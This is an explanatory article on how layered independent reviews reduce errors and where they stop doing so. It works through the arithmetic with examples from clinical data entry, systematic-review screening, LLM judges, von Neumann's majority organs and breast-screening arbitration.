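# Stacked independent checks: when two layers of consensus drive errors toward zero and when they do not

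## What one consensus layer does to errors

Layered checking is a way to get reliable answers from reviewers who each make mistakes. Several reviewers judge the same item separately. The answer passes if they agree, and otherwise the item goes to another round of review or to an expert. Clinical researchers work this way when they copy paper records into a database, and software developers do something similar with panels of language models that grade other models' output. If two reviewers each make few mistakes, and make them independently, they will seldom get the same item wrong. A second layer multiplies these small probabilities again, so errors that get through both layers should be very rare. Such errors can remain common, however, if the reviewers tend to get the same items wrong.

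Double data entry is probably the plainest example. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines it as two people independently entering the same form into a database and a third person settling any discrepancies. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, does the same with paper surveys. Its *Paper Survey Data Entry* procedure adds that neither operator sees the other's work.

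The judgments can be harder than typing, as when people screen abstracts for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies that bear on a medical question. Screening usually starts with thousands of abstracts from a database search, and two people read each one and mark it "include" or "exclude". *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 278,934 such decisions from 25 reviews. A single reader's decision conflicted with the final list of studies 10.76% of the time, and the rate ranged from about 6% to 21% across clinical areas. An abstract went forward if either reader included it. If both wrongly excluded it, it was dropped and the mistake could not be counted, so the 10.76% figure misses some errors. It also includes some that no reader could have avoided, because the abstract lacked information that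 the full text later supplied.

A *reviewer* is any person or program that judges an item. A *consensus layer* is a stage in which two or more reviewers judge an item separately and the answer passes only if they agree. A disagreement is a *conflict*. *Residual conflicts* are those that remain after all the layers, and the *adjudicator* is the expert or panel who decides them. An *agreed error* is a wrong answer on which every reviewer in the layer agrees, such as when both reviewers exclude a relevant study, and the layer passes it without a warning. The *single-reviewer error rate*, *p*, is the share of items that one reviewer working alone gets wrong.

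The last term is *independence*. Two reviewers' errors are independent if learning that one reviewer is wrong on an item does not change the chance that the other is wrong on it. This is stricter than IPA's rule that operators not see each other's work, because two typists in separate rooms can both misread the same smudged 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to infer that votes are independent because voters do not influence one another, since anything they have in common can mislead them all. For now, we assume the errors are independent.

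### Two independent reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no items and get 10% wrong, which is close to the error rate in abstract screening. The first reviewer is right on 9,000 items and wrong on 1,000. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer is wrong on a tenth of the items in each group.

| | Second reviewer right | Second reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
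| First reviewer right | 8,100 | 900 |
| First reviewer wrong | 900 | 100 |

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the 100 items in the bottom right corner are agreed errors. The reviewers disagree on the 1,800 items in the two cells of 900 and agree on the other 8,200. Of those 8,200, 100 (1.2%) are wrong. The layer cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2% among the answers it passes on, but leaves 18% of the items undecided. These counts are averages. In a particular batch of 10,000, the number of agreed errors would typically differ from 100 by about ten through chance alone.

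In general both reviewers are wrong with probability p². They conflict with probability 2p(1−p), where the 2 is there because either one may be the reviewer who is wrong. Both are right with probability (1−p)², so the share of agreed answers that are wrong is

p² / (p² + (1−p)²).

If the reviewers differ in skill, the product of their two error rates replaces p². Pairing the 10% reviewer with one who errs on 20% of items would give 200 agreed errors.

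| Single-reviewer error rate (p) | Items in conflict | Wrong answers among those agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 42% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

As reviewers become more accurate, conflicts and agreed errors both fall, but agreed errors fall by a larger proportion. Lowering each reviewer's error rate from 10% to 5% roughly halves the conflicts and cuts the agreed errors to a quarter. At the bottom of the table, two reviewers who toss coins agree half the time, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

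Conflicts between reviewers reveal only the errors they do not share. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, human reviewers screened 160 abstracts and disagreed on 22, or about 14%. If the reviewers were equally accurate and their errors independent, that rate implies that each had an error rate p of about 7.4% and that they made the same error on roughly one abstract. But the same 22 conflicts could have appeared if they had also made the same error on a dozen other abstracts.

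Data entry studies offer a rough test of the formula. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared entry methods on 21,608 check-box fields from patient questionnaires. Single entry left eight errors and double entry left one. Two independent typists with that single-entry error rate should have produced about 0.003 agreed errors in the entire set. One error is weak evidence, but pooled figures from Garza and colleagues point in the same direction. The error rate was 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, whereas 0.29% squared is less than 0.001%. The pooled rates come from different studies, most of them without a comparison group, so the gap is only a rough measure. Shared misreadings could explain it, but so could bad reconciliation. A third person who settled about a quarter of the conflicts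 wrongly would produce the whole 0.14% without any agreed errors. Published error rates for double entry combine these two sources, so the final error rate alone may not show whether the typists' errors were independent.

### More than two possible answers

Two reviewers can both be wrong and still disagree if there are several wrong answers to choose from. Let each item have m possible answers, one of them right. Both reviewers are wrong with probability p², as before. If mistakes spread evenly over the m−1 wrong answers, the second reviewer lands on the same one as the first with probability 1/(m−1). The rate of agreed errors is therefore

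p² / (m−1).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a version of this expression that allows for two different error rates to calculate how often two language models would pick the same wrong option on a multiple-choice test by chance. With five options, the running example would have 25 agreed errors instead of 100. The other 75 cases where both answers are wrong would become conflicts, which is a gain because someone will look at them again. Only about 0.3% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

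Assuming an even spread is convenient but often inaccurate, because some wrong answers are more appealing than others. An arithmetic problem may have one slip that most people make, and a diagnostic image may resemble that of one other disease. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of mistakes that go to each wrong answer, two reviewers who are both wrong give the same answer with probability q₁² + q₂² + …, and the agreed error rate is p² times that sum. Suppose 70% of mistakes go to one wrong answer and 10% to each of the other three. The sum is 0.52, so there are 52 agreed errors. If every mistake goes to the same wrong answer, the count is back at 100, however many options the question has.

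Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness*, prove a related result for repeated answers to one question: agreement can be both high and wrong only when a single wrong answer accounts for most of the answers. To measure how concentrated mistakes are, they had three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, read each chart in eight drawing styles that left the correct answer unchanged. On charts where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of all the wrong readings. This overstates how concentrated mistakes are in general, since it covers only charts where a wrong answer was the most common, and each set of eight readings came from one model, not eight reviewers. But these are the charts on which consensus gives a wrong answer, and on them the models behaved more as if they had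 one or two wrong answers to choose from than a long list.

### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

A layer that demands agreement leaves conflicts behind. Majority voting avoids them, at least on yes-or-no questions with an odd number of reviewers. With three reviewers the majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1−p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

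3p² − 2p³,

or 2.8% when p is 10%. In the running example that makes 280 wrong answers. One way to see where they come from is to let the third reviewer vote after the first two. The 100 agreed errors stand whatever the third vote is. The 1,800 conflicts now depend entirely on the third reviewer, who gets a tenth of them wrong, and that adds 180.

Majority voting lets through more errors than a two-reviewer consensus layer, 280 against 100, because it settles all 10,000 items and the consensus layer settles only 8,200. Requiring all three reviewers to agree leaves only 10 agreed errors and 7,290 right answers, with 2,700 items in conflict. Which rule is better depends on how harmful an undecided item is compared with a wrong one.

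The standard result on majorities is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It has two conditions:

- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right has no bearing on the chance that another is.

Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and that probability approaches 100%. With p at 10%, five reviewers would leave about 86 wrong answers in the running example, and seven would leave about 27.

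Adding reviewers reduces errors because they repair more answers than they spoil. One reviewer alone gets 1,000 of 10,000 answers wrong. Two more can overturn the first only when both disagree with it. Both are right on 81% of the 1,000 wrong answers, which repairs 810, and both are wrong on 1% of the 9,000 right answers, which spoils 90. That leaves 1,000 − 810 + 90 = 280 errors. Repairs outnumber spoiled answers by nine to one, the same as the ratio of a reviewer's right answers to wrong ones. This ratio holds each time two more reviewers join a larger panel, because they can change the result only where the existing majority leads by one vote.

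Adding reviewers increases errors when each reviewer is wrong more than half the time, because the added reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. If each is wrong on 60% of items, a majority of three is wrong on about 65%. For voters whose individual error rate p is below one half, Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that the majority of n independent voters is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(½−p)²). This bound is very loose for small panels. For three reviewers with p at 10%, it allows an error rate of 38%, when the true rate is 2.8%. The bound is still useful because it shows that errors shrink exponentially as the panel grows, but very slowly when p is close to one half.

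Taken literally, the theorem implies that a large enough crowd is practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this untenable and suggests treating it as an argument against the theorem's premises. That seems right, because the mathematics is sound and large groups do make mistakes, so at least one of the two premises must fail in practice. If reviewers are clearly better than a coin toss on the whole, the failing premise is probably independence.

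### Checks that only accept or reject

Many checks, such as a test suite run on a program or an editor's sign-off on a translation, only accept or reject an existing answer. Describing how reliable such a check is takes two rates rather than a single error rate. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calls them the *true-accept rate* β, the share of right answers that the check accepts, and the *false-accept rate* α, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A good check has β near 1 and α near 0.

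Their joint effect is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. A single reviewer in the running example produces 9,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, so the odds are 9 to 1. After a check, a fraction β of the right answers remains and a fraction α of the wrong ones. Aksu derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem:

odds after acceptance = odds before × β/α.

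Suppose a check accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Given 9,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, it passes 8,550 right answers and 500 wrong ones. This raises the odds that an answer is right from 9 to 1 to about 17 to 1, a factor of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9.

The same rule covers the two-reviewer layer if we treat the second reviewer as a check that accepts the first reviewer's answer whenever the two agree. On yes-or-no items, this check accepts 90% of the first reviewer's right answers (β) and 10% of the wrong ones (α). It therefore multiplies the odds by nine, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which matches the earlier count of 8,100 right and 100 wrong. The check rejects the items on which the reviewers disagree. The first reviewer was right on 900 of these and wrong on 900, so when two equally good reviewers disagree, you can't tell from their votes which one is right.

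When several checks are independent, each multiplies the odds by its own ratio. Checks are independent if wrong answers that pass one are no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next, and the same is true of right answers. Han shows that the rule fails if some wrong answers are harder to catch than others, because the errors that reach a later check are then mostly the hard ones. A check with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Aksu points out that a ratio below 1 is more useful, because swapping the verdicts produces a check that works.

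Overall accuracy, the share of items on which the check gives the right verdict, can hide all of this. Of the 10,000 answers from a single reviewer, 9,000 are right, so a check that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time. The independent second reviewer is also correct 90% of the time. But the second reviewer cuts the number of accepted wrong answers from 1,000 to 100, while the check that accepts everything removes none, since its β and α are both 1. As *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes, when one class is much more common than the other, always predicting the common one gives high accuracy.

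This happens with real checks. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 14 language models with those of human experts on feedback for 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so accepting most of it barely lowered their overall accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepting 83.8% of the valid feedback. Applying the odds rule to these rates gives the following comparison.

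| Check | Overall accuracy | β/α | Invalid share of what it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 92.5% | 1.0 | 7.5% |
| Accepts 96% of valid, rejects 25% of invalid | 90.7% | 1.3 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 1.8 | 4.3% |

The ranking by accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by β/α. On paper, a developer who picked the most accurate judge would do better with no judge at all. A strict judge can also reject valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro threw out about one valid piece in six, and whether that is acceptable depends on how easily one can get a replacement. But none of the three comes close to the factor of nine that an independent second reviewer provides in the running example. Reporting β and α separately avoids the mistake of choosing a judge by accuracy alone. Neither rate depends on how common wrong answers are, which is why Garza and colleagues prefer their medical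 equivalents, sensitivity and specificity, to a single error rate.

One consensus layer of two independent reviewers therefore sorts the 10,000 items into 1,800 visible conflicts and 8,200 agreed answers. Of the agreed answers, 8,100 are right and 100 are wrong, and someone would have to judge them again to tell which are which. The question is how many of the 100 errors a second layer would catch.

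## Adding a second layer when errors are independent

The number of the 100 agreed errors that a second layer catches depends on which items it reviews. "Stacking" can refer to at least three arrangements. In the first, a new pair of reviewers rechecks the answers on which the first pair agreed, which catches 99 of the 100 errors if errors are independent. In the second, the new pair reviews only the answers on which the first pair disagreed, so it never sees the 100 agreed errors. In the third, several small panels each take a majority vote and a second vote combines their verdicts, which is about as accurate as a single vote by somewhat fewer reviewers.

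### Rechecking the answers that passed

Suppose two new reviewers, each also wrong on 10% of items, judge the 8,200 items on which the first pair agreed. They don't see the earlier answers. An answer passes only if all four reviewers give it.

| | First pair right (8,100) | First pair wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Both new reviewers agree with the first pair | 6,561 | 1 |
| The new reviewers disagree with each other | 1,458 | 18 |
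| Both new reviewers contradict the first pair | 81 | 81 |

The 6,561 right answers and one wrong answer in the top row pass. The other 1,638 items become conflicts, which, added to the 1,800 from the first layer, makes 3,438.

In general, a wrong answer survives both layers with probability p⁴ and a right one with probability (1−p)⁴. A single panel of four reviewers who must all agree has the same rates, because the order of independent checks makes no difference. Using two layers only saves labor, because the second pair skips the 1,800 items on which the first pair disagreed and so avoids 3,600 judgments. If questions have m possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly, all four reviewers must also choose the same wrong answer, and the rate of surviving errors drops to p⁴/(m−1)³.

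Fewer right answers pass with each added pair. The share of items that pass falls from 82% with one pair to 66% with two. A third pair would cut the expected number of errors to 0.01, but only 53% of the items would pass.

In 1,476 of the 1,638 new conflicts, one new reviewer agrees with the first pair and the other does not. Accepting three votes out of four would reduce the new conflicts to 162, but 19 errors would pass instead of one. That rule would catch 81 errors and create two conflicts for each. Requiring unanimity catches another 18 errors but adds 82 conflicts for each, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does far more harm than an extra review.

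### Rechecking only the conflicts

Rechecking 8,200 answers may seem wasteful when 8,100 of them are right. Giving the new pair only the 1,800 conflicts takes less work. If these items are no harder than the rest, both new reviewers are right on 1,458 of them, both are wrong on 18, and they disagree on the remaining 324.

Nobody looks at the 100 agreed errors again, so they all remain, and the 18 new ones bring the total to 118. The second layer raises the number of settled items from 8,200 to 9,676, but 1.2% of them are still wrong, because any two reviewers who agree are right 81 times for every time they are wrong. If fresh pairs kept reviewing the leftover conflicts until none remained, about 122 of the 10,000 answers would be wrong, so adding layers of this kind moves the error rate toward 1.2% of all items rather than zero.

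The plan does save expert time. The adjudicator reviews 324 items instead of 1,800, in exchange for 3,600 more judgments by ordinary reviewers. This is worthwhile if one expert judgment costs more than about two and a half ordinary ones. The plan is misleading only if someone describes its result as "double-checked twice", because a reader could fairly take that to mean that one error survives when 118 do.

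### A majority of majorities

The remaining arrangement settles every item. Put nine reviewers in three groups of three and let each group take a majority vote. Each group is wrong on 2.8% of items, as the previous section found. The three groups' verdicts then go to a second majority vote, which is wrong with probability

3(0.028)² − 2(0.028)³ = 0.23%,

or 23 items in 10,000. If the same nine reviewers had voted together in one flat vote, only about nine items (0.09%) would be wrong.

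The grouped vote does worse than a flat vote because four wrong votes can beat five right ones. This happens when two groups each contain two wrong votes and the third contains none, as in 27 of the 126 ways to choose four wrong reviewers from nine. In the running example, these patterns add about 16 errors that a flat vote would avoid. Grouping can also correct an item that five reviewers get wrong, if three of them are in one group and each of the other groups has one. There are 27 of these patterns too, but they prevent only about two errors, because each requires one more reviewer to be wrong and is therefore one-ninth as likely as a pattern with four wrong votes. Grouping causes more errors than it prevents as long as p is below one half.

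Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, model animal groups, such as schools of fish, in which subgroups decide by majority and then combine their decisions. They attribute the loss to each subgroup passing on only its majority opinion, so that a vote of two to one counts the same as three to nothing. They measure the loss with the *effective group size*, the number of voters who would be equally accurate in a flat vote. In the running example, seven reviewers in a flat vote leave 27 errors and nine grouped reviewers leave 23, so the nine have an effective group size of slightly more than seven.

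The same is true of larger panels. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) compares direct votes with votes by groups. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) proves that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a direct vote is always more accurate than a layered vote by the same people, however many layers it has. In the paper's example of 81 voters, a direct vote needs 41 of them to carry a decision. With three groups of 27, as few as 28 can carry it, and with nine groups of nine, 25 can. A wrong minority needs the fewest votes when the number of groups equals the number of people in each, and the paper proves that for large panels this is also the least accurate way to divide them.

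Researchers had conjectured from earlier results that many small groups do better than a few large ones. Kao and Couzin find this true when the choice is between, say, five groups of three and three groups of five, but accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of groups. How reviewers are grouped also matters much less than whether they are grouped at all. At a 10% error rate, fifteen reviewers leave 2.1 errors per 10,000 items in five groups of three and 2.2 in three groups of five, compared with 0.3 in a flat vote.

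### When grouping is still worth using

The strongest reason to group votes is that nobody can take in all of them at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents, where a language model that combines other models' answers can read only a limited amount of text. If it can read W tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) and each message takes m tokens, it can combine at most W/m messages. If that limit is nine, a flat vote can use only nine agents, while two layers with groups of nine can use 81. The grouped vote is less accurate than a flat vote of 81 would be, but a flat vote of 81 exceeds the limit, and the grouped vote easily beats a flat vote of nine. Liu and colleagues conclude that central voting is best when it fits within the limit, and that layers are useful only as a way around it.

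Grouping can also help when participation is uneven. In one of Böttcher and Kernell's examples, many members of two groups abstain, so each of these groups casts three votes while a third group casts five. Voters in those two groups are mostly right, and voters in the third are mostly wrong. If their accuracies are 90% and 10%, a direct vote is right about 68% of the time and a grouped vote about 95%, because grouping stops the third group's higher turnout from giving it extra weight. Something similar could happen if careful reviewers skip many items and careless ones skip none. But a team that knows which reviewers are careless has better options than grouping, such as giving their votes less weight. Kao and Couzin also find that grouping can help when voters' errors are correlated.

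Grouping improves reliability when each part is less than 50% likely to work. This explains a result in Boland (2001), *Signatures of indirect majority systems*, that seems to contradict the discussion above. Boland considers machines that work as long as a majority of their parts work, and shows that if the parts fail at a constant rate, a grouped machine lasts longer on average than an ungrouped one with the same number of parts. This is because an aging machine spends a long time in which each part is more likely to be broken than working. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time are far above the 50% threshold, so grouping doesn't give them this advantage.

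### Repeating the layers

Grouping need not stop at two levels. Three panels of nine, each made of three groups of three, would use 27 reviewers, and L layers use 3^L. If e is the error rate of the verdicts that enter a layer of three-way votes, the error rate of the verdicts that leave it is

e → 3e² − 2e³,

and the result serves as e for the next layer. The new rate divided by the old one is 3e − 2e². This ratio is exactly 1 when e is one half and smaller than 1 when e is below one half, so the error then falls at every layer. Above one half, it grows. Reviewers who are wrong 60% of the time produce verdicts that are wrong 65% of the time after one layer, 72% after two and 80% after three.

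When e is small, the cubed term hardly matters and the new rate is about 3e². Multiplying both sides by three shows that three times the error rate is squared at each layer. After L layers, then,

error ≈ (3p)^(2^L) / 3.

For the running example, this predicts 300, 27 and 0.22 errors after one, two and three layers, and the exact figures are 280, 23 and 0.16. The exponent 2^L is the smallest number of wrong votes that can make the final decision wrong. With 27 reviewers in three layers, eight wrong votes can be enough, while a flat vote would take fourteen.

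This estimate works only if p is well below one third. At p = 40%, 3p is greater than one and the formula predicts that errors grow, although they actually fall, to 35%, 28% and 20% over three layers. Closer to one half, progress is slower still. *Lead* is a convenient measure here, meaning the chance that a verdict is right minus the chance that it is wrong. *Volatility of Boolean functions* (2015) rewrites the recursion in these terms, and a layer turns a lead of π into

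(3/2)π − (1/2)π³.

A small lead therefore grows by half at each layer, while the number of reviewers triples. Reviewers who are right 51% of the time have a lead of two percentage points. Ten layers, with 59,049 reviewers, bring their error rate down to about 7.5%. A flat vote would reach the same error rate with roughly 5,200 reviewers.

*Turing's Cathedral*, quoted in the blog post *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), describes how the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann used components of this quality in the early 1950s. They designed circuits that gradually improved a signal even though each part was right only 51% of the time. Their discussions with the mathematician John von Neumann influenced his own work on the problem, which added a complication that the arithmetic so far has left out.

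### When the vote count can be wrong

So far we have assumed that reviewers make mistakes but their votes are counted perfectly. In practice, a script may misread an answer, or the person who merges two files may copy the wrong entry. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could give reliable results if every part of it sometimes failed, including the parts meant to correct errors. The work began as lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956.

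He proposed running three copies of a machine and sending their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that reports whatever at least two of its three inputs report. The majority organ itself fails with probability ε, and when it fails it gives the opposite answer. Its output is wrong if most of the inputs are wrong and it works, or if most are right and it fails. Adding the two probabilities gives

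e → ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³).

With ε at zero, this is the earlier recursion. The table applies it to the running example, with each group's count failing independently.

| Layers of three-way votes | Errors, perfect count | Errors, count wrong 1% of the time | Errors, count wrong 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 280 | 374 | 1,035 |
| 2 | 23 | 140 | 1,051 |
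| 3 | 0.16 | 106 | 1,059 |
| Many | 0 | 103 | 1,066 |

When the count itself fails 1% of the time, the first two layers remove most of the errors and further layers remove almost none. Von Neumann shows that the error rate settles near ε + 3ε², where ε is the count's failure rate. It cannot go below ε because nothing checks the final count. When the count fails 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10.7%, so reviewers who start with a 10% error rate do better without the added layers.

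Von Neumann found that voting cannot improve any set of inputs once the count's failure rate, ε, reaches one sixth, or about 16.7%. A three-way vote multiplies a small lead by at most 3/2, and a faulty count then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The lead can grow only if the product of these factors is greater than one, which requires ε to be less than 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, every extra layer brings the result closer to a coin toss. Liu and colleagues' model leads to the same limit for three-way votes by independent agents when the count is perfect but each message has a chance ε of being misread.

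*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a short proof of von Neumann's limit and extends it to larger votes. Five-way votes tolerate a failure rate of up to about 23%, and nine-way votes about 30%. A larger vote tolerates a less reliable count because it amplifies a small lead more, but its final error rate still cannot fall below ε.

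Once the count fails one sixth of the time, voting stops helping even reviewers who are barely better than a coin toss. Good reviewers need a much more reliable count, so one sixth is not a suitable target. At p = 10%, a three-way vote reduces errors only if the count fails less than about 7.6% of the time. One sixth also applies only to repeated votes on the same question. For a machine that computes new results from earlier ones, von Neumann's construction needed ε below 0.73%, because some components then combine different inputs and the inputs' errors add up. This stricter limit was specific to his design. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) recounts that Hajek and Weller later raised the limit to one sixth for circuits in which each component's output goes to only one other component.

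Von Neumann also found a way to get below the floor at ε, which he called *multiplexing*. At every step, the machine carries the result on a bundle of many lines instead of reducing it to a single signal. The bundle means "yes" if nearly all its lines carry a yes, and "no" if nearly none do. One failed component then spoils only one line, and with enough lines the chance of a wrong result can be as small as the designer likes, provided ε is small enough. For a review team, the equivalent would be several separate tallies of the same votes, with an alarm if they differ. This takes little work when a script does the counting, but more when a person or a language model has to interpret each reviewer's answer first.

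### When two layers drive errors toward zero

The second pair of reviewers cuts the 100 errors to one only if they recheck the answers that passed and their errors are independent of the first pair's. In particular, they must find the 100 items that the first pair got wrong no harder than the others. If those items were harder, and each new reviewer independently got half of them wrong, about 25 errors would survive.

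Each reviewer must also be right more than half the time. If they aren't, requiring agreement still reduces the number of errors, which can hide the problem. Suppose every reviewer is wrong on 60% of 10,000 items. One pair passes 3,600 wrong answers and two pairs pass 1,296. But the number of right answers falls faster, from 1,600 to 256, so the wrong share of what passes rises from 69% to 84%.

The steps around the reviewers have to be more reliable than the result of the review. A script that mistakenly marked one conflict in a thousand as agreed would pass three or four unsettled items, more than the single error that survives both pairs. Adjudicating the conflicts is a larger risk, because two layers leave 3,438 of them and an adjudicator who got only 1% wrong would reintroduce 34 errors.

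## Sending the remaining conflicts to experts

An adjudicator who decides the residual conflicts will get some of them wrong. Let q be the share of conflicts that the adjudicator decides wrongly. The final answers then contain errors from two sources:

final error rate = agreed errors + conflicts × q.

For one pair of reviewers this is

p² + 2p(1−p)q,

or 100 + 1,800q errors in the running example. A perfect adjudicator leaves 100 errors, and one who gets 5% of the conflicts wrong leaves 190. If q is 10%, the adjudicator is just a third voter, and 280 errors remain, as in a majority vote of three.

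The 100 agreed errors remain however good the adjudicator is, because the adjudicator never sees them. Breast screening in England works this way. Two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and an adjudicator, called an *arbitrator* in screening programs, decides when they disagree. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) notes that the arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading", where sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches. An arbitrator who sees only the women whom one reader flagged can dismiss false alarms but can't find a cancer that both readers missed.

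### How the expert's error rate changes the best design

If a second pair of reviewers rechecks the agreed answers, one agreed error and 3,438 conflicts remain. If the pair rechecks the conflicts instead, 118 agreed errors and 324 conflicts remain. The table shows how many errors remain after an adjudicator decides the conflicts.

| Adjudicator's error rate on conflicts (q) | One pair only | Second pair rechecks agreed answers | Second pair rechecks conflicts |
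|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 118 |
| 1% | 118 | 35 | 121 |
| 5% | 190 | 173 | 134 |
| 10% | 280 | 345 | 150 |
| 20% | 460 | 689 | 183 |

With a perfect adjudicator, rechecking the agreed answers is far better than the alternatives, but at q = 5%, rechecking the conflicts is better. The two designs perform equally when 1 + 3,438q = 118 + 324q, or when q is about 3.8%.

The ranking reverses because rechecking the agreed answers sends the adjudicator 1,638 more items. Only 99 of them had wrong answers, and the adjudicator can now introduce errors into the other 1,539. Once q exceeds 99/1,638, or about 6%, adjudicating these items adds more errors than it corrects, and the team would do better without the second pair. Rechecking the conflicts instead takes 1,476 items away from the adjudicator. The new pair gets 18 of those wrong, or 1.2%, so it is more reliable on them than any adjudicator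 whose q is above 1.2%.

These figures suggest saving the expert for evenly split votes. If all four reviewers judge every item and any answer with at least three votes passes, 37 errors pass and 486 items split two against two. With q at 5%, the final total is about 61 errors, less than half the lowest figure in that row of the table. This takes 40,000 ordinary judgments, compared with 23,600 when the second pair sees only the conflicts. The calculation assumes that reviewers err independently and that conflicts are no harder than other items, and the second assumption is almost certainly false.

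### Why experts make more mistakes on conflicts

Estimating q from the expert's usual error rate would be too optimistic, because reviewers disagree most often about hard items. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 items are easy and each reviewer gets 2.5% of them wrong, while the other 2,000 are hard and each reviewer gets 40% wrong. The average error rate is still 10%. But two reviewers will disagree on about 390 easy items and 960 hard ones, so the hard items, which are 20% of the whole set, make up 71% of the conflicts. An expert who gets 1% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones wrong has an error rate of 4.8% overall and 14.5% on the conflicts.

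Disputed mammograms seem to be harder to read. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) found that invasive tumors in Norway had a median diameter of 11 mm when only one reader had flagged the mammogram and 14 mm when both had. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), an audit of 5,635 arbitrations at an English screening service, found that 61% of the cancers in disputed cases measured 15 mm or less, compared with 48% of those on which the readers agreed.

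Experts also disagree about these cases. Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013), in *Arbitration of round masses*, gave 36 mammograms from one center's arbitration sessions to six pairs of experienced arbitrators. The pairs recalled between 39% and 81% of the women for further tests, and all six agreed on only a third of the cases. The pairs with the highest and lowest recall rates must have disagreed on at least 15 women. If each case had one right answer, those two pairs made at least 15 mistakes in 72 decisions, an average error rate of 21% or more. Wharton and colleagues chose round masses because they had noticed that arbitrators treated them differently, so the rate for other findings may be lower. Still, a q of 21% would leave about 480 errors in the running example after one pair of reviewers.

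Showing the adjudicator the earlier answers can cause further mistakes. When two equally good reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no item, their votes don't indicate which answer is right, but their names or seniority can still sway the adjudicator. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first had three sleep technologists discuss disputed recordings in person. The discussion favored the views of the most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. The researchers hid everyone's identity in the main study.

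The size of this anchoring effect is hard to measure. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers who could see the first reader's decision recalled 5.18% of women, compared with 4.73% for those who could not. But first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled 0.26 percentage points more women in the group where second readers could see their decisions. More than half of the 0.45-point gap may therefore come from other differences between the groups.

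A reviewer's reasons are more useful than their vote, because the reasons may point to a detail the adjudicator overlooked. Adjudicators are less likely to anchor on those reasons if they record their own answer before reading them.

### How often arbitrators dismiss real cancers

Breast screening is useful for studying adjudication because later diagnoses reveal some of the mistakes. A cancer that an arbitrator dismisses may cause symptoms before the next screening, which makes it an *interval cancer*, or it may be found at the next screening.

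Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, followed 65,779 women. The two readers disagreed about 332 of them and still disagreed about 183 after discussing the cases. A panel of three radiologists then referred a woman for tests if any of the three thought it necessary. It referred 89 women, 20 of whom had cancer, and dismissed 94, three of whom had cancer at the disputed site two years later. The panel dismissed three of the 23 known cancers, or 13%.

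A single value of q would describe this panel badly. If we count its referrals of 69 healthy women as errors along with the three cancers it missed, q is 39%. Most of these errors are unnecessary tests, which the panel's rule was designed to allow in order to avoid missing a cancer. As with checks that accept or reject answers, it is better to report the two kinds of error separately.

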